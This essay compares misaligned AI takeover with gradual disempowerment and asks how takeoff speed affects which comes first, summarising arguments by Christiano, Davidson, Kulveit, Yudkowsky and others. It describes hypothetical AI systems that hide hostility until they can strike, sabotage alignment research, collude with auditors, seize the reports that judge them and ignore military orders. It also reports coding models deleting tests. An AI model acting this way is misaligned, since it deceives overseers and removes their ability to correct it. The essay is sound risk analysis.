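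Duvenaud's best example of rapid cultural change is from 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and tried to retire GPT-4o. So many users had formed intense relationships with the old model that their outcry forced the company to change course. Duvenaud accepts that this wasn't disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted. The episode shows that people will demand resources for an AI they are attached to, but keeping one product running is a much smaller concession than handing over a government.

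Arnold's essay makes a stronger case about what could follow a takeoff than about what could happen during one. His 10 to 80 years begin after a takeoff that has gone well, so they aren't evidence that gradual disempowerment could finish before AI was able to take over. But the essay suggests that a society that got through a fast takeoff might have very little time to protect itself.

### Whether partly aligned AI would stay that way

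One commenter on Arnold's essay objected that many optimists instead expect AI to turn out to be aligned, even though nobody will have had a solution that justified confidence beforehand. Arnold agreed that his essay didn't argue against that view. His scenario needs AI aligned enough not to take over but not enough to protect people indefinitely.

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this middle state may be unstable. If disempowerment took years, people could spend those years using millions of superintelligent AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, to work on alignment.

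If the systems are aligned enough to make some progress on alignment research, they can help produce better-aligned successors, which then do better research, and this repeats until the problem is solved. If they are too misaligned to make much progress, they may be sabotaging the work while pretending to help, and the main danger is again a takeover.

Davidson also considers AI that aims only for a high score on each task, and so neither sabotages the research nor cares about it. This AI wouldn't stop people from finding better ways to check its work. He thinks people would probably notice the problem and try to fix it, and might end up with either truly aligned AI or AI that seeks power on a global scale. But he accepts that the partial misalignment might persist.

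Davidson then tried to describe a world in which it did. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt the companies' models for particular customers. To keep up, people have to use AI that gives them a little of what they want and diverts more than 99% of its effort to projects that are worthless to them. They adopt beliefs that justify this and prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent, while a shrinking share of the economy works on alignment. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes that big were unlikely.

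Krueger expects competitors to leave even a known solution to alignment unused, because safety would reduce performance too much. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain: they stay rich and powerful for the next hundred years, and then their AI does whatever it wants. Everyone who accepts gains an immediate advantage, which pressures others to do the same. Davidson replied that this story still involves misalignment, since an aligned AI would keep representing its owner. Krueger disagreed, because the owner had freely traded the distant future for power today.

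Davidson and Krueger could both be right, because AI might solve alignment quickly and people might still not use the solution. Davidson's argument is strongest against a slow drift caused by technical problems, since a longer drift gives AI more time to fix them. It gives much less reason to think that people would choose the aligned system when a less careful rival was about to overtake them. A fast takeoff could make that choice harder by turning a developer's small lead into a much larger advantage.

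### Losing control without a seizure of power

The word "gradual" may also mislead people about how long the process would take. Kulveit and colleagues don't give a minimum time. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Benjamin Todd suggested in a summary of the paper that it could take 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

He also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years, through economic competition or psychological dependence on AI, but human extinction only after 10 to 20, because capable robots are hard to build. Mowshowitz found these early-2025 estimates plausible and didn't rule out that the point of no return had already passed. The shorter estimates would fit within a window of a few years, but they are guesses, and nobody has shown how a society would lose control that quickly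 without a takeover.

Kulveit and Duvenaud both use the British monarchy to show how people can lose power while formally keeping it. The UK's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs duties in the 13th century. The king once had a large say in those duties and could spend the money, but he now has almost no say.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that British kings lost their power largely through violence and the threat of it. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and his son James II was overthrown after he too defied Parliament. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, having seen what might happen if they refused. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries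 followed by the surrender of others, which is much closer to the usual takeover story.

The same commenter thought persuasion had also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, so aristocrats read arguments for giving power to the people, and some were convinced. AI that produced most of the world's culture might similarly persuade people to give up power. But brilliant writers like Voltaire were scarce, so the French court put up with his opinions for the sake of his wit. AI can produce engaging work cheaply, so even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of it, people might still have something they enjoyed just as much.

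Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, fits better. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs who were building the new industries. Yet they captured little of the new wealth, and no one had to overthrow them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is a reason to doubt that the people who own the AI economy at the start will keep it. The example shows that a ruling group can lose power without a coup, but the aristocrats' decline took generations, so it doesn't show that this can happen in a few years.

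If "gradual" means "without a seizure of power", gradual disempowerment doesn't contradict a fast takeoff, but some versions of the danger are still incompatible with one. Duvenaud conceded to Greenblatt that the paper's main scenario involves a sustained period of technological unemployment, and most of the historical changes the paper uses as comparisons took decades or centuries.

### What the danger requires in a fast takeoff

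For gradual disempowerment to come first in a fast takeoff, people would have to lose control for good within perhaps a year or two. AI could change markets and institutions quickly, but there is little evidence that people would permanently lose control in that time.

For the danger to remain after the window has closed, the process can take as long as it likes, but several other things have to be true:

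- AI is aligned or contained well enough that it doesn't take over.
- Keeping people in charge has a continuing cost, so that those who insist on it keep losing ground.
- People don't agree on limits while they can still enforce them, although Davidson expects them to respond as problems emerge.
- If everyone is to lose control, including heads of state and owners of AI companies, AI has to serve institutions or its own ends even when the people formally in charge object.

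The last condition is the hardest to defend, because those people would have the best advice and the most direct access to the AI's instructions. If it fails, most people could still lose their influence while a few kept theirs, which is roughly what Greenblatt and Davidson expect. Someone who counts that outcome as gradual disempowerment should set *h*, the later risk in the earlier model, much higher than someone who counts only a loss of control by everyone.

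## Whether a slow takeoff makes takeover unlikely

Even if a fast takeoff leaves no time for gradual disempowerment, a slow one doesn't necessarily make gradual disempowerment the main danger. A slow takeoff gives people time to lose influence step by step, but AI still eventually becomes able to take over, and by then it may be running the power grid, the police and the army. Whether takeover becomes less likely depends on what people and AI systems do during the extra years.

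### A slow decline followed by a sudden collapse

The best-known account of a slow AI catastrophe includes a takeover. In *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano (2019) doubts the usual picture of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He offers a two-part story in which AI is widespread in society and researchers have not solved intent alignment.

In the first part, AI gets better at whatever people can measure. An AI can learn to win votes for a candidate by testing many messages, but it can't learn by trial and error whether electing that candidate would lead to the kind of society the voter wants. So AI becomes much better at persuading people than at helping them decide. Automated law enforcement reduces the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the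 money to change the world, their advisers convince them that they have succeeded when they haven't.

People notice some of these problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, though, people need AI to make the corrections, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Countries that stop using these systems fall behind. Most people get richer for a while, and experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. There may be no moment when everyone can see that people have lost control.

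In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training and testing, because people then trust it with more. Occasionally one fails openly, like an automated company that disappears with the money. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from a breakdown than from behaving well. Christiano expects the breakdown to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, which makes the crisis worse and pushes other systems into unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too. Afterwards people can't get rid of the influence-seeking systems. People could also lose control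 without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then find that every attempt to respond fails in the same way.

Christiano thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but he is scared even if people have several years. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic failures to happen inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

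Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. In an online discussion with them, Greenblatt correctly objected that the essay describes such a scenario. Christiano doubts that AI's abilities will jump without warning, but he thinks people could live with very capable AI for years and then lose control of it quickly.

### Other takeovers in a slow takeoff

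In 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared well-known stories about AI takeover, including five with a slow takeoff. Christiano wrote three of the five, which are the two halves of his essay and a later story. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the fourth, about a "production web" of automated companies. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote the fifth. The table gives Clarke and Martin's reading of each story. "Quick fixes" are corrections that developers make case by case, without solving alignment in general.

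| Story | How people lose control | What AI must be able to do | How well quick fixes work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first part | People hand over more and more power | No seizure of power needed | Moderately |
| Christiano, second part | Many systems fail together in a crisis | Win after a crisis has weakened society | Badly |
| Christiano's later story | AI seizes the sensors and reports that people use to judge it | Win from a strong starting position | Less well than in the first part |
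| Critch's production web | Automated companies pursue output and nobody stops them | Win from a strong starting position | About as well as in the first part |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | One project's AI pulls far ahead and defeats everyone | Win with one project's resources | Too badly for testing to catch the problem |

AI seizes control in four of the five stories. Stories can't show how likely such a takeover is, but these do show what it would require. In a fast takeoff, people fail to respond because they have no time. A story about a slow takeoff has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying AI for years despite the warning signs. The usual explanation is competition, along with the money that AI makes for the people who could stop it.

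On the other hand, AI needs less ability to take over in a slow takeoff. Systems that already run factories and fly drones start with much of what they need, while a system that escapes from a laboratory has to acquire almost all of it.

Clarke and Martin's last column matters most for which danger comes first. In the first part of Christiano's essay, quick fixes work moderately well. If they worked better, people would stay in control, and if they worked worse, the systems would end up misaligned enough to seize power violently. The same slow takeoff could therefore end in gradual disempowerment or in a takeover, depending on how hard alignment is. If quick fixes hardly work at all, though, early disasters might persuade people to stop.

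In Christiano's later story, people try hard to fix AI but still fail. For example, a factory's AI colludes with the auditors and reports a great quarter although no revenue came in. People patch each such failure and tighten oversight. But the systems find it easier to control what people see than to give them what they want, and they eventually use force to keep the reports good forever. Christiano regards this as a world where society handles AI more competently than he expects but alignment is somewhat harder.

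Kokotajlo's 2019 story describes how an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a slow takeoff, even though people often assume that rivals could keep up. In the story, a government or research group centralises its work and gains a strong lead. Its AI then buys more hardware and spends more effort on improving itself, until it can defeat all opposition.

A simple calculation shows how a modest lead could become decisive. If two projects grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage over the follower is:

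2^(lead / doubling time)

Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead of a rival. If both double their capabilities every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If growth later speeds up to a doubling every two months, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. But rivals may also use the time a slow takeoff gives them to copy or steal the leader's work. If they cut the lead to one month, the leader is again only 1.4 times as capable. So a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a balance of power, although a leader has to protect its secrets for longer than in a fast one to become dominant.

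### How lost influence could prepare a takeover

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, wrote in the discussion with Kulveit and colleagues that the subject interested him partly because he thought gradual disempowerment made takeover more likely. He compared it to a race between AI developers, which also raises the risk of takeover, but thought gradual disempowerment had a more general effect. He acknowledged that the paper says little about this.

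Douglas was replying to a critic who thought people would be fairly safe as long as AI had no strong legal rights, didn't lie egregiously and didn't get caught up in a world war. Douglas expected the limit on legal rights to be the first of these protections to start failing. Even if the law gave AI no rights, competition would push people to let it make decisions, and they would struggle to oversee those decisions. An AI that later tried to take over would already have much of the access it needed.

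The idea of a "disempowerment spiral" describes the process in more detail. In such a spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to that same threat. When organised crime takes over a city, for instance, it intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes its next crimes easier. People need three abilities to stop a threat:

- They have to notice it and work out what to do. AI that wrote the news and briefed officials could make this harder.
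- They have to cooperate. AI could make this harder by spreading distrust, or by giving each group advice that served only that group.
- They have to be able to act on their decision. If AI ran the police, the banks and the power grid, people might have no way to do so without its help.

A society that had gradually handed its institutions to fairly harmless AI might be unable to resist a different, power-seeking system, just as a person whose immune system has been weakened by HIV can die of an otherwise minor infection.

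People might not know when they had passed the point of no return, because an organisation often finds out whether it can still do something only by trying. Christiano's military leaders, for example, learn that they have lost control only when they give an order.

Supporters of this idea admit that they have no rigorous argument that most existential risks work this way. AI could also improve all three abilities, for example by helping people spot threats or negotiate agreements. A slow takeoff gives both effects more time, so the idea explains how disempowerment could lead to takeover but doesn't show that it would.

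European colonialism suggests an objection to the whole picture of gradual change, because a slow trend can hide sudden, decisive losses of power. Colonization took several centuries, but Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Clive in India won short, violent campaigns with better technology and many local allies, and these campaigns decided who ruled.

An AI might have good reasons to act the same way. It could make decisions faster and more coherently than a government. Many people distrust AI and might turn against it as its power became obvious, so an AI that wanted control would do better to seem harmless and then strike. This is a strong objection to the idea that slow change makes sudden violence unlikely. But the fact that the conquerors had local allies also supports Douglas's view, because it shows how much an attacker can gain from a society's existing divisions.

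Yudkowsky has described how a hostile AI might use a slow takeoff. If it already had a 90% chance of winning, it could hide its hostility while it raised that chance to 99%, then to 99.9999%. It would act only when waiting no longer helped, so years without an incident would be little evidence that the AI was safe.

This assumes that the AI can wait without much risk. If its developers might discover its goals, or a rival company might soon build something stronger, the AI might have to act while its chances were still poor. A failed attempt could give people the clear warning that Christiano fears they won't get.

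### Whether three more years would help

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, published an essay in 2025 arguing that building superintelligence this decade would lead to catastrophe. MIRI wrote that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A critic replied that this wasn't true of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing or programming. A defender of MIRI accepted that the claim was exaggerated, and suggested saying instead that people usually can't compete with AI for more than a handful of years. The defender then asked whether three years with near-human AI would change the conclusion.

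The critic thought a slow takeoff would make takeover about three times less likely, because strongly superhuman AI would arrive after human-level AI had already been doing programming, computer security and AI research for years. Everyone would know that such systems existed, and researchers could use them for safety work. Another person on MIRI's side thought nobody could predict with much confidence what would happen in those years, and preferred to work towards a pause.

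Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff doesn't remove the central difficulty. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. However much the keepers learn from the young dragon, their methods have to work the first time it is that strong. He argued that this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and that raising 100 dragons with different owners doesn't help either.

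The critic agreed that no plan could remove all the risk, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was making the stronger claim that the methods would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though they differ in many ways. The critic was most worried about AI that already wanted power and was waiting until it could get it. But AI may be able to scheme long before it can take over the world, so researchers could study scheming while it is still fairly harmless. The critic thought that if the methods kept working until AI could replace AI researchers, the methods would probably also work for one more tenfold increase in computing power.

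Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical in which 24 things change when AI becomes able to kill the people testing it. If researchers see early signs of 12 and correctly imagine another 6, the remaining 6 will still surprise them.

Whether six surprises are too many depends on how dangerous each one is. If each independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 6%. Yudkowsky's count doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, and an AI looking for weaknesses would make every surprise more dangerous.

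He also doubted that companies would use the time well. He noted that coding models were already deleting tests they couldn't pass and that nobody had stopped development to fix the problem. The critic has the better argument about what people could achieve in three years, since they would have more evidence and much better tools, but people may not do all that they could.

A slow takeoff might even make people less careful. Before the first nuclear test, scientists checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and others later studied whether CERN's particle collider could destroy the world. Both projects had an obvious moment of danger. In a slow takeoff, each new model might seem only slightly riskier than the last, so nobody would examine any single step as closely. Thirty steps that each carried a 1% risk would carry a combined risk of about 26%. People also stop checking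 tools that usually work, such as calculators. But in a slow takeoff, governments could see which projects were becoming dangerous and have time to intervene.

Even the critic's estimate might not put gradual disempowerment first. In the illustrative model from earlier, with a three-year window and *m*, the chance of takeover once AI is capable of it, at 0.3, takeover has a 28% chance. Dividing *m* by three reduces that to 9.2%, still slightly above the 7.8% chance of gradual disempowerment. (The other inputs are the same as before, with no later risk.)

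### Resistance and conflict

All these accounts need an explanation of why people don't stop the process. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, and he gives historical examples. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for limits on AI.

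Jedlička imagines society dividing into two blocs. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies' owners and staff, and everyone else whose income depended on AI. Their opponents would be people who had lost their jobs or their independence. People's beliefs about the situation could matter as much as the facts. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval before anyone built it. He calls this a "social singularity".

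He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union might protect displaced workers better than the United States, while China's government could control companies' use of AI more tightly. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence at the same time, though countries that limited AI might still fall behind.

Resistance may fail, though. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Serious conflict is also the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects dependent societies to collapse. Resistance could therefore stop gradual disempowerment or create an opening for a takeover.

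Resistance might work better against visible, gradual harm than against a sudden attack. The US government took airport security far more seriously after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A society can still respond after a serious but limited blow, but a successful takeover would leave nobody able to learn from it. If slow change provokes effective resistance, the takeovers that remain possible in a slow takeoff are mostly those that people don't anticipate.

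### Rivals or stages of one process

Researchers who connect the two dangers disagree about their order. Duvenaud and Douglas think gradual disempowerment could come first and make takeover easier. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz says people face gradual disempowerment only after they have solved alignment well enough to survive. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the idea more useful as a way of looking at misalignment and the concentration of power, and doesn't treat it as an important separate risk.

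If takeoff is slow and alignment remains unsolved, the most plausible order is gradual disempowerment followed by takeover. Over the years, people would give AI more access and trust and become less able to manage without it. Both changes would help any system that tried to take control. Either danger could still occur without the other.

Takeover and gradual disempowerment overlap, so their ranking can depend on how one counts. In the earlier model's ten-year case, people's growing weakness could raise the chance of takeover from 24% to 36%, while the chance of gradual disempowerment is 19%. The extra 12 percentage points are takeovers that would have failed, or never started, if people had kept their influence. Takeover ranks first if one classifies outcomes by how they end. But if one counts those 12 points as gradual disempowerment because keeping people in charge would have prevented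 them, gradual disempowerment leads by 31% to 24%.

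## How researchers' assumptions match the risk they rank first

Among eleven people who have argued publicly about these dangers, those who expect a fast takeoff tend to rank misaligned takeover first, and those who expect a slow one tend to rank gradual disempowerment first. But several of them give reasons that have little to do with takeoff speed, and they would probably keep their ranking if they changed their forecast.

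The eleven include Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, and Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on AI safety forums. The table lists Kokotajlo, Kulveit, Krueger and Critch under the danger they have stressed, which is weaker evidence than an explicit ranking. A blank cell means the person left that question open in this debate.

| Person | Timeline | Takeoff | Alignment | Danger put first | Main reason |
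|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | | Little time near human level | Very hard | Takeover | The methods have to work the first time AI is strong enough to kill everyone |
| Byrnes | No date; needs a new kind of AI | Sudden once someone invents it | Very hard, with no plan yet | Takeover | AI that chooses actions by their results becomes ruthless |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researchers in 2027 | One to two years | Hard to get right in a race | Takeover | Companies press on despite warnings |
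| Greenblatt | | | May need only a one-time delay | Takeover, with human power grabs also a worry | Aligned AI would help at least some people keep power |
| Davidson | | Up to a year from human level to superintelligence | AI's help probably either solves it or fails badly | Takeover and extreme concentration of power | Aligned advisers would warn the people in charge |
| Nesov | A breakthrough could come at any time | Months after a breakthrough | | Gradual disempowerment, until a breakthrough | Today's AI can't learn deep skills quickly |
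| Duvenaud | | Gradual at first | May well fail | Some gradual disempowerment, then a takeover | People lose touch with the state before anyone seizes it |
| Kulveit | | Mostly continuous | Gradual, and perhaps never finished | Gradual disempowerment | Institutions serve people less well than they seem to |
| Krueger | | | Costly to verify, even if solved | Gradual disempowerment | Competition rewards those who hand over control |
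| Critch | | Slow, in his best-known story | Quick fixes work moderately well | Runaway automated companies | Nobody stops companies that pursue output for its own sake |

Yudkowsky, Soares, Byrnes, Kokotajlo and Davidson all expect AI to pass through the human level quickly, and all put takeover first or joint first. MIRI's essay *The Problem* gives one reason to expect this. Giving an AI ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a human baby's head. AI is therefore unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. If so, there would be little time in which AI could replace people but not yet defeat them.

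### Small steps and a sudden breakthrough

Takeoff speed matters most directly in an exchange between Nesov and a forum essayist who ranks gradual disempowerment first. The essayist's reason is that each new AI model is only slightly more capable than the last. In the usual takeover story, a new system wins because it is far smarter than everything else. Soares described something like this in 2022, when he guessed that one team's AI would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. A system only slightly better than its predecessors would have to outwit many other AIs almost as capable, some of them assigned to watch for takeover attempts.

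The essayist proposes to keep things that way. The most capable AI that people already trust would supervise its successor, and would have far more computing power to do it with. If the successor turned out to be misaligned, its supervisors would catch it and developers could try again. The essayist accepts that this wouldn't bring the risk of doom below 1%, but thinks it could plausibly keep the risk under 25%.

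Developers can choose to take small steps, but it is less clear whether they will. Kokotajlo has described war games at the AI Futures Project in which mildly superhuman AI systems told company chiefs that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down. The chiefs overruled them, saying that rivals would race ahead. When a commenter raised this, the essayist answered that chief executives shouldn't have the power to overrule their safety teams. That rule is sensible, but companies may not adopt it. Governments would also have to restrain any developer that was less careful than the leaders.

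Small steps don't guarantee a slow takeoff either. The essayist imagines people aligning an AI that is 1.1 times as smart as they are, which then aligns one 1.1 times as smart as itself, and so on. Twenty-five such steps would increase intelligence more than tenfold. That would take about two years with a new model every month, or about six months with a new model every week.

Nesov disagrees about why superintelligence is dangerous, and argues that the danger depends on whether an AI can outperform humanity, not on how far it is ahead of the previous model. Weaker AI systems strengthen whoever can direct them best, which for now is humanity. Once a superintelligence could direct them better, it could use them for its own ends, or switch them off and take their hardware. The essayist replied that the older systems would be suspicious of the new one and would have more resources.

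But Nesov agrees with the essayist about the near future. As long as language models can't learn deep skills quickly, Nesov thinks gradual disempowerment is the default, and that it leads to extinction or a permanent loss of control even without superintelligence or obvious misalignment. Nesov also thinks a breakthrough in learning could come at any moment, and that people could then permanently lose control within months. This might take longer if the breakthrough came now, but probably not if it came after about 2030 to 2035, when there will be much more computing power and many more robots.

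Nesov's ranking therefore depends on whether gradual disempowerment becomes irreversible before someone makes the breakthrough. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. They are then equally likely to come first. If the breakthrough's chance is 20% a year instead, it comes first about 70% of the time. Nesov gave no such figures, but someone who did could work out a ranking from them.

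Another commenter has described the general form of this dispute. If superintelligence can't emerge within a few years, people will have time to work out alignment and control as they go, and gradual disempowerment is a relevant worry. The two ways to reject that picture are to argue that superintelligence could arrive suddenly, or that it will be so different from earlier AI that earlier work won't prepare anyone for it, however slowly it arrives.

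### Kulveit on continuous change

Kulveit's views of takeoff and alignment both stem from his belief that reality is mostly continuous. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he objected to dividing AI systems into weak ones, which can't kill people but can't help with alignment either, and strong ones, which could help but will kill people by default. He thinks sudden changes sometimes emerge from gradual ones, but that people can often see them coming, and that many apparent jumps prove gradual when examined closely. He wrote that with good enough oversight and tools for seeing inside AI systems, developers could slow down before a catastrophe.

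A participant in the later discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* described what this seems to imply. If alignment also improves bit by bit, there will be no single day when researchers finish it and hand everything over to AI. People would have to stay involved for decades at least. They might build powerful systems that seemed perfectly aligned in every test but had faults that showed only over many years. AI might also lack skills that companies had little reason to develop, including the ability to solve problems like gradual disempowerment.

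Kulveit also doubts that "what people want" is a stable target, because people's values conflict, even within one person. He thinks an AI that kept refining these values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He recalls discussing this with Christiano years ago and concluding that it was close to a crux between them. He does see some hope, because today's AI systems already extend people's values to new cases, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

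Someone who shares these assumptions has reason to doubt both parts of the usual takeover story, since AI is less likely to surprise everyone with a sudden jump in capability and developers can probably correct the crudest forms of misalignment. The assumptions point instead to a long period in which AI is good enough to trust but not to leave in charge.

The weak point in Kulveit's 2022 argument is the word "long". Another participant replied that continuous progress in alignment could still be very fast, and might take AI from partly to almost fully aligned within months or a few years. Decades of human involvement would require progress to be slow as well as continuous, and Kulveit's argument addresses only whether it is continuous.

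### Rankings that would survive a different forecast

Yudkowsky expects fast progress, but his comparison with a growing dragon shows that he doesn't think his conclusion depends on it. In an answer to this kind of argument, quoted in the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that they can't learn from earlier experiments and failures. A slow takeoff would still allow only one first critical try, but with more practice beforehand. Scott Alexander suspects that speed matters more to Yudkowsky and Soares than they say, and that they imagine a single AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice".

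Byrnes would still fear takeover if his forecast of a sudden jump proved wrong. In his February 2026 interview, he said language models are friendly because they imitate people. He thinks AI that instead chooses whatever leads to a desired result, by planning or trial and error, becomes ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

He then considered what would happen if language models could invent whole new fields, which he doubts. They would have no human examples to imitate, so they would have to keep the ideas that worked and discard the rest. The longer they learned this way, the more diluted the kindness they had picked up from human writing would become. A gradual route from today's models would therefore also end with ruthless AI. This part of his argument can be tested, since it becomes harder to defend if companies keep increasing the share of training that rewards results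 and the models stay as cooperative as they are now.

Davidson and Greenblatt rank takeover above gradual disempowerment mainly because they expect aligned AI to help people keep power. That expectation could be true at any takeoff speed. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sets three conditions for treating gradual disempowerment as an important risk of its own. A scenario must not depend crucially on misalignment, must disempower everyone instead of leaving a few people in charge, and must be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. He says he hasn't heard one that meets all three.

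Greenblatt made a similar judgement when Krueger argued that people would fail to cooperate. He thought it at least somewhat plausible that a race to hand power to AI could lead to power-seeking by misaligned AI, human power grabs, the use of weapons such as engineered diseases, or industrial growth so explosive that it boiled the oceans. He also thought it fairly plausible that conflict would kill more than half of humanity. But of these dangers, he thought only power-seeking by misaligned AI was very likely to disempower everyone.

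Davidson ranks gradual disempowerment below takeover, arguing that a gradual process would give people time to notice the problem and use AI to fix it. A slower takeoff would strengthen this argument, whereas the usual argument for the same ranking is that a fast takeoff would leave no time for gradual disempowerment. Davidson doesn't make the usual argument, although he forecasts a fast takeoff.

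Krueger identified two disagreements with Greenblatt, about how well the world's institutions work now and about how far competition decides what happens. He sees corruption, coercion and failures of cooperation almost everywhere, and expects AI to make them worse. He accepts that AI could help fix them but doubts that anyone will have enough incentive to use it that way, especially within a few years. A fast takeoff would leave even less time for those incentives to change. Greenblatt answered that such problems usually waste resources or shift power between people, without taking it away from people altogether. Krueger replied that bureaucracies and automated decision systems had already been gaining power at people's expense.

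A different forecast of takeoff speed would weaken these researchers' case for gradual disempowerment more than their case for takeover. Nesov would expect takeover first after a breakthrough, and Duvenaud has conceded that faster change would be a good objection to the scenario in his paper. Yudkowsky, Byrnes, Davidson and Greenblatt all have reasons to rank takeover first even if takeoff is slow. Krueger is the main exception, since the competition he describes doesn't need a slow takeoff.

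### Stated probabilities

Few people have given separate figures for the two dangers. When 80,000 Hours asked Duvenaud in August 2025 to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, he gave only a total, a 70–80% chance of doom by 2100. By "doom" he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are dead. They might, for instance, survive only as poor digital copies that nobody runs.

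Duvenaud's estimate depends heavily on what he values. He expects competition to replace people with something better at growing, which would probably care about nothing he considers important. When asked what his estimate would be if he thought a busy future full of such beings was good, he lowered it to 5–10%, although the future he expected was much the same. Most of the remaining risk was that a single stable power would take charge and impose the wrong values.

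A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* gave the dangers separate probabilities: about 40% for gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, about 20% for AI scheming against people, and about 10% for scheming that leads to a direct takeover after developers have taken precautions. These precautions include "AI control", which means methods for preventing harm from an AI even if it is misaligned. The commenter also expected people to love AI so much that they might willingly trade influence for speed and comfort, as some junior programmers were already doing with coding assistants.

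The 40% combines two outcomes that Davidson and Greenblatt treat separately, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. If three-quarters of that 40% were the chance that a few people end up with all the power, the chance that everyone gradually loses control would be 10%, the same as for takeover. The commenter and Davidson could then agree on how likely each outcome is and still seem to disagree about which danger comes first.

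Another forum participant estimated the total risk of doom at 20–30%, assuming that people make substantial efforts to prevent it. Most of that risk came from the difficulty of managing complex systems of many AIs and from an economy that no longer depends on people. The participant expected developers to align individual systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over. Davidson and Greenblatt reached the opposite ranking, also largely because of their view about alignment. They think aligned AI would protect people from gradual disempowerment as well as takeover, whereas this participant thinks it would protect them mainly from takeover.

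### What studies of disagreement have found

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement on a larger scale in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then compared pairs of pessimistic and optimistic arguments to find "root" disagreements, those that didn't follow from another disagreement.

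| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected from how often they made them. They disagreed about present facts about half as often. The remaining disagreements, about 4%, were over definitions.

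Takeoff speed mattered a great deal in one disagreement that Koçak and colleagues describe in detail, between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. One of their root disagreements was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements followed from it. They also disagreed about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of people finding defences against new technologies applies when there is no second chance.

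This supports the idea that beliefs about speed help separate optimists from pessimists. It doesn't show that they separate people who fear takeover from people who fear gradual disempowerment, because the study counts both as pessimists. The sample is also limited to guests invited by one podcast host. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking how well the models had extracted the arguments, not how well the models had judged which arguments conflicted and why.

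The low share of disagreements about values also needs careful interpretation. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months similarly found that they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. But LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so they have little to dispute about that. Gradual disempowerment raises harder questions, such as whether gradually replacing people with AIs would be bad if the AIs had good lives. Duvenaud's two estimates show how much the answer can matter.

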